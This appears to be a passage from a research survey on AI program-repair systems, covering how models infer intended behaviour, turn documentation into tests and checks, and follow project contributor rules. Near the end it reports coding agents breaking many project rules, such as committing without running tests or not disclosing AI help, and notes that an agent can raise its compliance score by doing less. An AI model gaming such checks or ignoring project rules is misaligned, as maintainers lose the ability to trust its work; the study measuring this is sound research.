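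Even a perfect assessor could compare the plan only with the evidence that BRIEF collected. If the spreadsheet method that crashes on empty cells had no comment, and its only test checked for a crash, a plan to skip empty cells would be grounded, consistent, complete and concrete. It would still be wrong, because the method should count empty cells as 0. The evidence allows several readings of the intended behaviour, and a plan can meet all four criteria while mentioning only one of them.

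### Systems that infer intent from other evidence

Three other repair systems write out the intended behaviour before patching. *SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024) starts from a bug report. VibeRepair, by Zhu and colleagues, starts from the faulty code and its failing tests. SpecTune, which Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) present in *Enhancing Program Repair with Specification Guidance and Intermediate Behavioral Signals*, starts from a full description of a programming problem. The table gives the fairest available comparison for each.

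| System | Infers intent from | What it writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIEF | Comments, failing tests and code | A plan with seven fields | 327 of 835 bugs, compared with 203 for ReinFix alone |
| SpecRover | A bug report and code | The intended behaviour of each function it reads | 31.0% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 26.7% for the best rival using the same main model |
| VibeRepair | Faulty code and failing tests | A description of the function, which it then corrects | 314 of 829 bugs, compared with 291 for ReinFix |
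| SpecTune | A problem description, code and tests | Conditions that should hold at points inside the program | 55.0% of attempts, compared with 50.3% for ChatRepair alone |

#### SpecRover

A bug report usually describes how the whole program should behave, while a patch changes particular functions. As SpecRover searches a project, it writes down how each function it reads should behave for the program to behave as the report describes.

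In one task, a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn crashed because the code tried to convert text labels to numbers. SpecRover wrote that `check_array` should skip this conversion when an array contains non-numeric text. The first patch dealt with only one of two conversions. A reviewing model identified the other from the error output, and the second patch was correct.

Ruan and colleagues report that SpecRover improved on AutoCodeRover, the system it builds on, by more than 50%. But AutoCodeRover got its score using GPT-4, while SpecRover mostly used the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also never ran SpecRover without the statements of intent, so it is unclear how much those statements helped.

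The researchers compared 101 of the statements with the titles of the developers' own fixes, and 72 (71%) expressed a similar intent. The rate across all tasks is probably lower, because the sample included only tasks in which SpecRover had changed the same methods as the developers.

SpecRover's reviewer had the same weakness as BRIEF's assessor. Of the 52 patches it accepted, 26 were correct. In the whole test, 42 of the 119 tasks got a correct patch, so the reviewer's approval raised the chance of a correct patch from 35% to 50%. "Correct" means only that the patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the researchers read all 93 of SpecRover's passing patches on SWE-bench Lite, they judged only 56 equivalent to the developers' fixes.

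#### VibeRepair

VibeRepair fixes code without a bug report or separate documentation. A model first describes the faulty function step by step. Zhu and colleagues write that this description "inherits the defect". The model then compares the description with the failing tests, infers what the function should have done and corrects the description. It writes new code from the corrected version, and if that code fails a test, it revises the description again.

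Another Commons CLI bug, Cli-20, shows why the revisions matter. The faulty method split arguments such as `--foo=bar` in two without checking that `--foo` was a valid option. VibeRepair first inferred that the method was meant to treat everything after an unknown option as ordinary text. A failing test showed that this mishandled a later option, `-a`, and VibeRepair's revised description of the behaviour led to a patch that passed.

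On Defects4J with GPT-4o, VibeRepair fixed 314 bugs correctly, 23 more than ReinFix's published total with the same model. It tried at most 15 patches per bug, while ReinFix could try up to 45. When VibeRepair could fall back on code-analysis tools and a database of past fixes, it fixed 352 bugs, more than any version of BRIEF, although BRIEF used newer models and ran on a slightly different set of bugs.

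VibeRepair's lead over ReinFix again shrinks on newer bugs. On one set of 27, VibeRepair with the extra tools fixed 13 and ReinFix fixed 10. On another set of 27, with a different model, each fixed 10. Zhu and colleagues did not compare VibeRepair with the same model writing patches directly from the same evidence, so we can't tell whether the description itself caused the gain.

More information didn't always help VibeRepair. On the newer part of Defects4J, it fixed 178 bugs when it used the extra tools only after a failure. Always using them cost about three times as much and fixed 174, a difference that may be due to chance.

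#### SpecTune

SpecTune breaks a program into parts and writes a postcondition for the end of each part. The postconditions are executable, so SpecTune can test its statements of intent by running the faulty program, which BRIEF can't do with sentences. It calculates two numbers for each postcondition:

α = passing tests that reach the point and satisfy the condition / passing tests that reach the point

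β = failing tests that reach the point and satisfy the condition / failing tests that reach the point

If α is low, the condition is probably wrong, because it conflicts with runs that gave the right answer. If β is 1, the condition holds in every failing run that reaches it, so it doesn't help find the fault. SpecTune normally keeps conditions with an α of at least 0.9 and a β below 1.

One program had to print `SEGMENT` if two of four sticks were together exactly as long as a third stick and no three sticks formed a triangle. The faulty code decided this by comparing the longest stick with the total length of all four. SpecTune wrote the condition that the lengths of two sticks must add up to that of a third stick, and placed it where the program prints `SEGMENT`. All 18 passing tests that reached that point satisfied the condition (α = 1), and none of the 7 failing tests did (β = 0), so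 the fault had to be in the code that chose that branch.

Le-Anh and colleagues tested SpecTune on 180 faulty solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-competition site. They added it to ChatRepair and to AgentCoder, a system in which several model roles work together, and ran each with two models. The share of attempts that passed all the tests rose by 1.9 to 4.7 percentage points. The passing patches are only plausible because nobody checked them for correctness, but each problem had at least 50 tests.

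The filters themselves had a small effect. In a setting with no feedback between attempts, 47.3% of attempts passed with both filters and 44.1% passed without them. But the 47.3% comes from the best of nine threshold settings that the researchers tried on the same problems. The average across all nine was 45.7%.

The most useful finding may be that only 19% of GPT-4o-mini's unfiltered conditions were usable with both thresholds set at 0.8. Another 45% conflicted with too many passing runs, and the remaining 36% held in nearly every failing run as well. The model had a complete description of the problem, which few real projects have. Plans in plain sentences may contain just as many mistakes, and a system can't find those mistakes by running the program.

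### When the inferred intent repeats the fault

All four systems let the model see the faulty code while it works out what the code should do. VibeRepair's first description illustrates the risk that a model will mistake what the code does for what its developers wanted.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with tests, which are also statements of intended behaviour. They had five models write solutions to short programming tasks and kept the solutions with hard-to-detect faults. Models then wrote tests for the same tasks. The tests exposed 25% of the faults when the model worked from the task description alone, but only about 14% when it had seen the faulty code. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help.

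Hiding the code therefore helped, but the tests still missed three-quarters of the faults. The faults were subtle, and the model may also have misread some descriptions in the same way both times.

The effect also appears in large projects. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, inserted small faults into 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and had a model write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, while only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. The comparison is somewhat skewed, because the researchers had the model revise each test until it passed on the faulty code. They did this because existing test generators work the same way.

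In a repair loop, a test that requires the faulty behaviour passes before the repair and fails once the fault is gone, so the system would reject the correct patch as a regression. A wrong rule in a repair plan could have a similar effect by steering the model away from the correct patch before it writes any code.

Failing tests give VibeRepair and BRIEF some protection, much as the warning about a bug did in Twist and Zhang's experiment. But a failing test corrects the model only for the inputs it covers. For other inputs, the model has to rely on documentation, convention or the faulty code itself.

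Another remedy is to hide the code while the model infers the intent. The system in *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) shows the model only a function's name, parameters and documentation comment. The model therefore can't copy the fault, but the result depends on the comment. In one case, the comment for a function that calculates a triangle's angles did not make clear that the side lengths must be positive. The resulting specification allowed sides of −1, and a checking tool reported a false bug.

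A repair system needs to see the code, since BRIEF fixed only 91 bugs without code context. But it could first write out the intended behaviour from the documentation and tests, and then read the code to find where it differs. None of the four systems separates these steps.

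## Turning sentences into tests and other checks

Of the four systems that write out the intended behaviour, only SpecTune writes it as executable conditions, which a repair system can run on every patch. But another model, or less often a person, has to translate the sentences into code. If the translation is wrong, the repair system will enforce the wrong requirement.

### From one sentence to a failing test

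Suppose a Java method has this comment and code:

```java
/** Repeats s n times.
 *  Throws IllegalArgumentException if n is negative. */
static String repeat(String s, int n) {
    StringBuilder out = new StringBuilder();
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) out.append(s);
    return out.toString();
}
```

For n = −1, the loop never runs, so the method returns an empty string instead of throwing the exception. A system can turn the comment's second sentence into a failing test in five steps.

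1. It separates the condition ("n is negative") from the outcome (the method throws `IllegalArgumentException`).
2. It matches the words to code. Here, "n" is the method's second parameter, "negative" becomes `< 0`, and the exception is a standard Java class.
3. It writes an assertion, a condition that the program checks as it runs. If n is negative, the method must not return normally, so the assertion `n >= 0` has to hold whenever the method returns.
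4. It chooses an input that meets the condition, such as n = −1, and writes a test with it.
5. It runs the test and sends the failure to the repair model.

```java
assertThrows(IllegalArgumentException.class, () -> repeat("ab", -1));
```

The repair model now has the exact input and the exception that the method failed to throw. It can add `if (n < 0) throw new IllegalArgumentException();` at the top of the method, and the system then runs the test again.

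The fourth step matters because an assertion can't reveal a bug until a test calls the method with an input that triggers it. In an experiment in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), a model had to test the rule that a list's chunk size must be at least 1. It tested 0, which the faulty code rejected, and missed a bug that appeared at −1.

### Early translators

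Before language models, researchers wrote the translation rules by hand. Toradocu (2016) turns Java comments about exceptions into checks for tests. Jdoctor (2018), from an overlapping team, also translates comments about parameters and return values. C2S (2020) relies less on fixed patterns and searches for a formal condition that fits the comment.

A pattern for "if [parameter] is negative" works on the example, but "if n is below zero" needs another pattern, and a phrase like "consume a quoted string" is hard to cover with any pattern. In *SpecProbe*, Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2026) criticise these methods for needing a lot of manual work and generalising poorly. Zhai has experience with this problem from working on C2S.

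### Postconditions written by language models

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2024) had language models turn natural-language descriptions of methods into postconditions, which are conditions that must hold after a method runs. SpecProbe builds on their work. Its prompt contains the method's documentation and signature and an outline of the surrounding classes. It leaves out the method's body so that the model can't copy the fault from it.

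A postcondition often has to compare values from before and after a call. One method in the Apache Commons Lang library should "consume" a quoted string by moving a position marker past it, but the faulty version sometimes left the marker where it was. The format that Endres and colleagues used let the model write only a single condition that runs after the call. The model wrote `pos.getIndex() > pos.getIndex() - returnValue.length()`, which compares the new position with that same position minus the length of the returned text, so it holds whenever the text isn't empty.

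SpecProbe's format has separate fields for values saved before and after the call. Its model saved the old position and required the new one to be greater, which exposed the bug.

The table compares the two approaches on Defects4J. A condition counts as right if it compiles and holds in every test of the fixed code. A bug counts as caught if at least one of the ten conditions written for each method holds on the fixed code but fails on the faulty code.

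| Model and format | Right on the first try | Right at least once in ten | Bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, single condition (Endres and colleagues) | 32.0% | 66.0% | 35 of 525 (6.7%) |
| GPT-4o, single condition | 46.5% | 74.3% | 57 of 726 (7.9%) |
| GPT-4o, SpecProbe's format | 45.3% | 87.1% | 88 of 726 (12.1%) |
| SpecProbe's own small model | 43.0% | 80.5% | 80 of 726 (11.0%) |
| GPT-5.5, SpecProbe's format | 71.7% | 88.4% | 233 of 726 (32.1%) |

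Both measures overstate how useful the conditions would be for repair. A condition can count as right even if it hardly restricts the method's behaviour. To count the bugs caught, Zhang and colleagues used the fixed code to discard wrong conditions and the developers' fixes to choose which methods to check, neither of which is available when a system repairs a new bug.

When SpecProbe's model wrote only one condition per method, it caught 31 bugs (4%). It also wrote one condition for each of 500 methods that the fixes had not touched, and 84 of these conditions (17%) raised false alarms. False alarms would therefore probably outnumber real ones even if a system checked only faulty methods. Ten other alarms were more useful. Three revealed clear contradictions between the documentation and the code, and seven came from unclear documentation.

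GPT-5.5 is much better than the other models, but its lead may be smaller on new bugs. On 29 bugs fixed in July 2025 or later, 82.4% of its conditions were right on the first try, but it caught only four bugs (14%). If its true rate were still 32%, it would catch four or fewer only about 2% of the time. GPT-4o and SpecProbe's model caught about the same share of these bugs as before, so GPT-5.5 may have memorized some of the Defects4J fixes during training.

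The type of bug also matters. SpecProbe's model caught 14 of the 37 bugs that the developers had fixed by adding a single return statement, but none of the 39 that involved reading or writing streams of data. In one of those, a method added a line break to empty input. The documentation didn't mention empty input, so the model had no sentence to translate.

When a condition catches a bug, it can also help locate the fault. In one Apache Commons Math bug, a distance calculation overflowed and produced an invalid number, which caused a crash in another file. The distance method did not appear in the error report, but SpecProbe's condition that distances can't be negative failed in that method. For 76 of the 80 bugs SpecProbe caught, the faulty method was missing from the original error report.

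Expecto, a system from about the same time, writes complete specifications in a formal language. It checks them against example inputs and outputs using a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas. SpecProbe instead checks its conditions by running the project's tests.

### Conditions that are true but useless

A postcondition can be true of the correct program without ruling out the faulty one. For the case-insensitive sort in the first section, the result must have as many names as the input:

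```python
assert len(result) == len(names)
```

The faulty version also passes this check, because it returns all the names in the wrong order. A check on neighbouring names would catch the fault:

```python
assert all(a.lower() <= b.lower() for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
```

This check fails for A, C, b and passes for A, b, C. But it would also pass for an empty list, so it would accept a patch that deleted every name, which the first check would reject. Which conditions are useful therefore depends on the fault, and a repair system usually needs several.

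Researchers measure a condition's strength by inserting small faults into a correct program and counting how many of the faulty versions it rejects. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) did this for assertions at points inside a program. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder wrote assertions that held in about 63% of the correct runs that reached them, but rejected only 26% of the relevant faulty versions. An assertion such as `len(intervals) >= 0` is useless because it is true of every list.

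GPT-5.5 has the same problem to a lesser degree. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 164 short Python tasks, with ten attempts at each. At least one attempt was right for 92.1% of the tasks, but it produced a condition that also rejected every faulty version for only 64.0%.

Only 5% of the correct conditions from SpecProbe's model were always true, and most of the others still caught no bug, so filtering out the always-true ones does little to help. Asking for stronger conditions can make them too strict. Of the conditions that failed, 46% required more than the method guarantees, often by specifying an exact return value where the documentation only limited it.

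Le-Anh and colleagues addressed both errors with SpecCoder, which trains a model on assertions that hold on a correct program and reject at least 90% of the relevant faulty versions. After training, the Qwen model's assertions held in 81% of correct runs and rejected 68% of faulty versions.

### Tests written from a checklist

A test writer needs the right result for each input. In a July 2026 experiment, Haeri and Ghelichi changed one line of the test writer's prompt to measure how much supplying that information helps.

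Each task began with a short description, or ticket, that left out some edge cases. One model wrote a program from the ticket alone. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote tests without seeing the program, and the failing tests guided a repair. A hidden set of handwritten tests then checked whether the repaired program was correct.

The ticket for a function that limits a number to a range did not specify what should happen if the lower limit is above the upper one. The models wrote `max(lo, min(x, hi))`, which returns 10 when the number is 5, the lower limit is 10 and the upper limit is 0. The researchers' checklist had four rules for this function, including one that such limits must cause an error.

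The main experiment covered eight tasks. Two models each wrote three programs per task, and 30 of the 48 programs had bugs. Each test writer produced as many tests as the task had rules (four or five), except where the table notes otherwise.

| What the test writer received | Bugs caught | Programs correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket only | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| Ticket only, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 | 42% |
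| Ticket and a request to list the behaviours first | 2 of 30 | Not reported |
| Ticket and a request to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Ticket and the rules as a paragraph | 27 of 30 | Not reported |
| Ticket and the rules as a checklist, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 | 100% |

Without any tests, 38% of the programs were correct. The checklist beat the request for edge cases by 40 points. In a larger comparison, Haeri and Ghelichi added Claude Opus 4.8 and gave the edge-case version a second round of repair. The checklist then led by 38 points, 100% correct to 62%, for each of the three models that wrote programs.

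The changed line gave the test writer rules that the ticket lacked. The table shows that these rules caused most of the gain. Presenting them in a plain paragraph worked nearly as well as using a checklist, while asking for a list of behaviours without the rules achieved almost nothing.

The rules also prevented false alarms. On three tasks with less obvious behaviour, tests written without the rules rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with 0% for tests written with them. One function converted a positive number to an Excel column name. The test writers without the rules tried 0 and assumed it should cause an error, but the reference program returned an empty string.

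#### How far the result applies

The large gain comes partly from the experiment's design. The tickets left out rules that the hidden tests checked, so a test writer with those rules was bound to do better. Haeri and Ghelichi reply that the hidden tests went beyond the checklist and that the checklist missed 3 of 12 bugs on four further tasks. So success wasn't automatic, but the experiment still mainly measures how much worse the results are when a requirement is left out.

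None of the versions in the main comparison gave the rules to the model that wrote the program. That model might have avoided most of the bugs if it had had the rules from the start, leaving fewer for the tests to catch.

The researchers wrote the rules, but a repair system would have to find them in a project's documentation. When a model had to work out the rules from the ticket, it got only part of the benefit. The tasks were also small functions. On eight tasks that were hard because of the algorithm rather than missing rules, the researchers found no bugs in 45 programs, so the tests could not help.

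Within these limits, the effect looks real. Over 18 tasks, the checklist did better on nine and tied on the other nine. If the checklist made no difference, one version or the other would win all nine untied tasks about 0.4% of the time. The paper gives 0.2% because it counts only wins for the checklist. On code from two real libraries, transformers and NLTK, the checklist caught 90% of the bugs, compared with 40% for the edge-case request.

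### A contract before and after a failure

*Executable but Wrong* (Ding, 2026) tested whether documented requirements that help a test writer also help the model that writes the code. The programs were in Strudel, a language for making music in a web browser.

A user might ask for a drumbeat on every quarter of a cycle. A program that contains `late(1/8)` runs and plays music, but every beat is late. Ding's system, StruSpec, turns requests like this into a structured contract that covers the tempo, timing, pitch range and number of notes. It then runs the program and compares every note with the contract. Of 4,000 programs from four models, 81% compiled but only 16% met every requirement.

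In one experiment, the models received the contract before they wrote anything.

| What the model received | First attempts that met every requirement |
|---|---|
| The request | 556 of 2,400 (23.17%) |
| The request and a correct contract | 448 of 2,400 (18.67%) |
| The request and an automatically translated contract | 421 of 2,400 (17.54%) |

Only 46 of the 600 translated contracts (7.67%) matched the intended one. But translation errors can't be the main reason for the lower scores, because a correct contract lowered them almost as much.

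Ding suggests that the models had to reconcile two versions of the same requirements and turn the contract's units and labels back into code. The results by type of requirement fit this explanation. The correct contract helped with timing and pitch but lowered success by 15.6 points on tempo, where the contract and the program use different units. Ding did not test the explanation directly. The effect also varied by model, from a loss of 11.8 points for GPT-5.6-terra to almost no change for GLM-5.2.

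The contract also helped models repair programs after a failure. Ding gave two models 600 faulty programs and three attempts at each. With a general message that the program had failed, GLM-5.2 repaired 31 programs and DeepSeek V4 Pro repaired 26. When the message also identified the broken requirement, the wrong note, the expected value and the responsible code, they repaired 96 and 115 respectively.

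Most of the programs remained broken. For 142 of them, the contract referred to instruments that had no matching track in the program, so the system couldn't check the music. The step that failed was matching words to code, the second step in the `repeat` example. Excluding those 142, the success rates with detailed feedback were 21% and 25%.

Ding's results are compatible with those of Haeri and Ghelichi because the contract only repeated requirements already in the music requests, while the checklist added rules that the ticket had left out. As Ding acknowledges, the experiment doesn't show that a specification would harm a model working from a vague request. For repair, it suggests that a system shouldn't give the model a second, more formal version of a requirement it already has. The system can instead use the formal version to check patches and return the details when a check fails.

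### Assertions inside a faulty program

AssertRepair, which Le-Anh and colleagues introduce alongside SpecCoder, also gives the repair model details of a failed check. It runs the faulty program on an input that causes a failure and reports to the model which internal assertions fail. In one program that merges overlapping intervals, for example, the intervals must be sorted by starting point before the merge. If the code sorts them by end point, an assertion after the sort fails before the program produces a wrong answer.

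The researchers tested AssertRepair on faulty solutions submitted to Codeforces. The table shows how often the first patch passed every test. SpecRover, adapted here to contest problems, gives the model statements of intent in ordinary sentences.

| Qwen2.5-Coder model | No specification | SpecRover | AssertRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| 14 billion parameters | 23.7% | 23.5% | 24.1% |
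| 32 billion parameters | 26.1% | 27.9% | 28.3% |

AssertRepair had the highest score in every row, but it led SpecRover by less than one percentage point each time, or about one of the benchmark's 150 problems. With three attempts, the 32-billion-parameter model scored higher with SpecRover (33.8%) than with AssertRepair (33.3%).

The models in the AssertRepair results also had SpecCoder training, which includes practice in writing correct programs, so some of the gain may come from that practice rather than the assertions. The assertions describe contest problems with complete statements, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with a project's documentation.

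### From instruction files to checks on an agent's work

Rules about code style and commands need a different kind of check, because breaking them may not change the program's output. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns instruction files into small programs that check an agent's code and commands.

One of Sharma's examples is a rule in the instruction file for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The rule covers arrow functions, a short way of writing functions in JavaScript and TypeScript. Developers should put parentheses around the parameters only when necessary, so `(x) => x + x` is wrong and `x => x + x` is right.

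ContextCov handles such a rule in four steps.

1. It splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the heading "Backend" applies only to the backend.
2. A language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense alone, and decides whether it concerns commands, source code or the project's structure.
3. A coding agent writes a Python program that checks the rule. If the rule requires judgement, the agent writes instructions for a reviewing model instead.
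4. The checks run while another agent works on the project. If one fails, that agent receives the rule and the details of the violation, and tries again.

For the arrow-function rule, the check searches the code's structure for a single parameter in unnecessary parentheses. When an agent writes `(event) => {...}`, ContextCov reports the file and line and suggests `event => {...}`. ContextCov checks commands before they run, and intercepts `npm run compile` because VS Code's instructions forbid it.

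The words "when necessary" make the arrow-function rule hard to check. TypeScript requires parentheses around a parameter with a declared type, as in `(x: number) => x + x`. A check that only counted parameters would flag this correct code, and removing the parentheses would stop the program from compiling.

#### Results with ContextCov

Sharma tested ContextCov on SWE-bench Lite, using instruction files that a model generated from the projects' contributor guides and configuration files. ContextCov turned the instruction files into 788 checks.

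The checks reported 5,435 possible violations in the projects' existing code. Human reviewers examined 384 of these reports and judged 83% correct.

The table compares three versions of an agent running GPT-5.2. All three had the instruction file, and two also got up to five rounds of feedback.

| Feedback to the agent | Patches with no reported violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 159 of 300 |
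| Comments from a reviewing model | 50.3% | 157 of 300 |
| ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 172 of 300 |

The compliance scores favour ContextCov because the same checks provided both the feedback and the score. They show that an agent can correct what a check reports, but not that it followed the rules as the maintainers meant them, since an agent that changed compliant code to satisfy a false alarm would also score well.

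Whether a task counts as solved doesn't depend on the checks. Sharma reports that a gap as large as the one between ContextCov and no feedback would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That figure doesn't account for the study's three comparisons, and a simple correction would raise it to about 9%. The agent with ContextCov also had more chances to revise its patch than the agent without feedback. However, the agent with a reviewing model had the same number of chances as the one with ContextCov and solved no more tasks than the agent without feedback. The checks probably didn't make the fixes worse, but it is less certain that they improved them.

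Sharma interprets ambiguous rules strictly. For example, "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if the developers meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a false alarm leads developers to write a clearer rule. This works if a developer is there to clarify the rule, but an agent working alone may follow the wrong interpretation.

### When the translation is wrong

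Small mistakes in translating "throws IllegalArgumentException if n is negative" have different effects on repair.

| Test made from the sentence | Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| n = −1 must cause `IllegalArgumentException` | None | Accepts the correct patch and rejects the faulty code |
| n = 0 must cause `IllegalArgumentException` | Treats "negative" as "not positive" | Rejects the correct patch |
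| n = −1 must return normally | Reverses the rule | Rejects the correct patch and accepts the faulty code |
| n = −1 must cause any exception | Omits the type of exception | Accepts a patch that crashes for an unrelated reason |

Language models do make such mistakes. The documentation for one Apache Commons Lang method specifies that the method returns `null` for `null` input. The reasoning of SpecProbe's model included this rule early on, but several thousand tokens later the model generated a condition that the result must never be `null`. That condition would reject a correct patch in any test with `null` input.

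Another example involves the JFreeChart method that inserts a tooltip into a web page. Using the format of Endres and colleagues, a model wrote a condition requiring the output to contain the tooltip's original text. But a correct patch has to replace special characters with HTML codes, such as `<` with `&lt;`. For a tooltip with such a character, the faulty code meets the condition and the correct patch fails it.

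Zhang and colleagues present SpecProbe's version as an improvement because it converts `<` and `>` before the comparison. As printed, though, it doesn't convert quotation marks, the characters that caused the JFreeChart bug described earlier, so it still rejects the correct patch if the tooltip contains one.

A wrong test can also lead to a wrong patch, because the repair model tries to make the test pass. In one task from Haeri and Ghelichi, a function had to write one hour as "1h". Tests written without the rules required "1h 0m 0s", and the model repaired the programs to match. None of the resulting programs was correct, while all those repaired with the checklist were.

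Haeri and Ghelichi also deliberately damaged the checklists. When they removed the rules about invalid input, the tests caught 6 of the 30 bugs instead of all 30. When they added a rule that described the buggy behavior as correct, the tests still caught all 30 bugs, but 15 of 87 tests checked for the wrong result and would reject a correct patch.

A repair system can find some translation errors by running each new check on the tests that passed before the repair, as SpecTune does. If an existing test confirms that `repeat("ab", 0)` returns an empty string, it will contradict the check that requires an exception when n = 0. If no existing test covers the input, a person has to compare the check with the sentence it came from. ContextCov makes this easier by storing the original wording of each rule next to its check, in a file that developers can edit before the checks take effect.

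## Coding guidelines and rule violations

Giving coding agents a project's written rules reduces violations, but many remain. In the largest controlled comparison, Dang and colleagues found that agents broke about 43% of the applicable rules when they had a link to the project's guidelines and about 34% when they had the rules in a local file. The file made almost no difference to how many bugs they fixed.

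The rules cover things like commit messages, test style, changelogs and the disclosure of AI help, and a project's tests rarely check any of these. In one run, an agent fixed a Django bug and passed every test, but its patch used `assertTrue` where Django's guidelines require `assertIs`.

### From contributor guides to 823 checkers

Dang and colleagues built a benchmark, SWE-CC, from the contributor documentation of the 12 Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. They used Claude Opus 5 to turn the documentation into checkers, small programs that each determine whether an agent followed one rule, broke it, or did nothing the rule applied to.

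1. The model reads the contributor pages and some files that those pages don't link to, such as pull request templates. It reads templates as raw text, because maintainers often put instructions in comments that a web page hides.
2. It splits the text into single rules, each with a precondition and a postcondition. This step produced 1,759 rules.
3. It drops duplicates and rules that a program can't judge from an agent's work, such as those that depend on a reviewer's taste. That left 989.
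4. It drops recommendations, which left 823 mandatory rules.
5. It writes a checker for each rule and tests it on invented examples, normally one that meets the rule, one that breaks it and one to which it doesn't apply.

SymPy's 71-character limit for commit messages shows how a checker works. In simplified form:

```python
def precondition(run):
    return run.commits          # every commit the agent made

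def postcondition(commit):
    return len(commit.first_line) <= 71
```

If the agent makes no commit, the first function returns nothing and the rule is counted as neither followed nor broken. Django has a nearly identical rule with a limit of 72 characters, but its documentation allows exceptions, so the model classified it as a recommendation, and SWE-CC has no checker for it.

Most rules are harder to check than a character limit. Only 294 checkers determine exactly whether a rule was followed, while the other 529 (64%) test for a visible sign of what the rule requires. For example, Django requires the first line of a commit message to be in the past tense. Its checker accepts a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms, and it agreed with a human reader on 99.6% of 3,661 commits. Other approximations are cruder. scikit-learn requires developers to list deprecated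 functions in its API reference, but the checker tests only whether the agent edited the list, so an agent could add the wrong name and still pass.

Two people with software engineering experience independently reviewed 150 of the checkers. They agreed on 94% of their verdicts and accepted an average of 87.2% of the checkers, weighted by project size. So roughly one checker in eight is probably faulty, most often because it applies a rule to work that the rule doesn't cover. Dang and colleagues left the faulty ones in the benchmark.

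### A link to the rules or a file

The experiment used the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, and the agents also had to make a real commit and write a pull request description. Four models attempted every task in two agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. In half of the 8,000 runs, the prompt included the web address of the project's guidelines and an instruction to read them before starting. In the other half, the agent got the same instruction, but the extracted rules were in a local file.

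| Average across models and agent programs | Link | File |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable rules followed | 56.9% | 65.7% |
| Tasks solved | 82.8% | 82.2% |
| Rules broken per solved task | 7.7 | 6.6 |

Compliance rose by about 9 percentage points. The gain averages about 13 points when only the exact checkers are counted, so the approximate ones don't explain it. Even the best combination, DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands, followed only 71.2% of the applicable rules with the file.

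The experiment had no setting without guidelines, but most runs with a link to them came close to one. The prompt told agents to fetch the guidelines, but they tried in only 28.9% of those runs and obtained text in 12.6%. Some failures were technical, such as limits on how much output the agent could receive. In OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Luna tried to fetch the guidelines in 75.6% of runs, while Gemini 3.7 Flash tried in 2.8%.

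A local file solved most of this problem, because agents opened it in 91.6% of runs. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 in mini-SWE-agent, which opened the file in only 42.6% of runs and improved by one point. But agents that had nearly all the rules in their context still broke many of them, so finding the rules is only part of the difficulty.

The study's percentages have different denominators. Agents with a link broke 43.1% of rules, a figure that covers all tasks but counts only rules on which a checker reached a verdict. Dang and colleagues also report that agents broke 7.7 of the 22.6 rules that applied in an average solved task, or 34.1%. The 22.6 includes rules that the checkers could not judge, for example because a verdict would have required running the whole test suite. In an average run with a link, the checkers reached a verdict on about 18 rules, and 7.7 is about 43% of 18,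 so the two results agree. The 34.1% is unrelated to the similar share of rules that agents broke with the file.

About half of the violations in solved tasks happened while the agent was working, for example when it committed a change without running the tests first. A reviewer who saw only the finished patch would miss these.

### Which rules agents followed more often

The file helped much more with some kinds of rule than with others. The table averages the results for the two agent programs.

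| Kind of rule | Rules | Example | Followed with link | Followed with file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 40 | Write the first line in the past tense (Django) | 61.7% | 88.6% |
| Pull requests and releases | 57 | Add a changelog entry (Astropy) | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Code quality | 35 | Pass the project's formatting tools (Django) | 41.3% | 55.3% |
| AI assistance | 37 | Disclose which AI tools you used (Django) | 18.0% | 28.7% |
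| Tests | 160 | Name test files `test_*.py` or `*_test.py` (Astropy) | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Language style | 163 | Don't raise a bare `Exception` (Astropy) | 84.1% | 85.5% |
| Special changes | 107 | Keep data files under about 100 kB (Astropy) | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| Documentation | 224 | Give every public function a docstring (Astropy) | 62.5% | 61.9% |

Compliance with commit rules improved most, probably because these rules are arbitrary. Django requires an issue number in the commit message and Flask prohibits one, so a model can't infer the rule from general experience of Python projects. A model that knows the rule can easily follow it. Commit rules account for nearly half of the total fall in violations, although they make up only 5% of the rules, according to the counts in the paper's appendix.

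Compliance with language style rules hardly changed because agents already followed most of them. Models learn common Python style in training, so a file that repeats it adds little.

For pull requests and releases, compliance rose by 17 points, but the number of violations fell by only about 5%. Agents with the file did more of the work these rules cover, so more of the rules applied. An agent can also raise its compliance rate by doing less. In one of Dang and colleagues' examples, a one-line commit with no pull request text passed all 6 of the rules that applied, while a much fuller contribution passed 23 of 24.

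The results for the last two rows cover only a small part of the guidelines. A rule about docstrings applies only if the agent writes or edits documentation, and most rules for special changes concern work such as retiring an old function. Across all 8,000 runs, 304 of the 823 rules never applied, so the experiment can't show whether agents would follow them.

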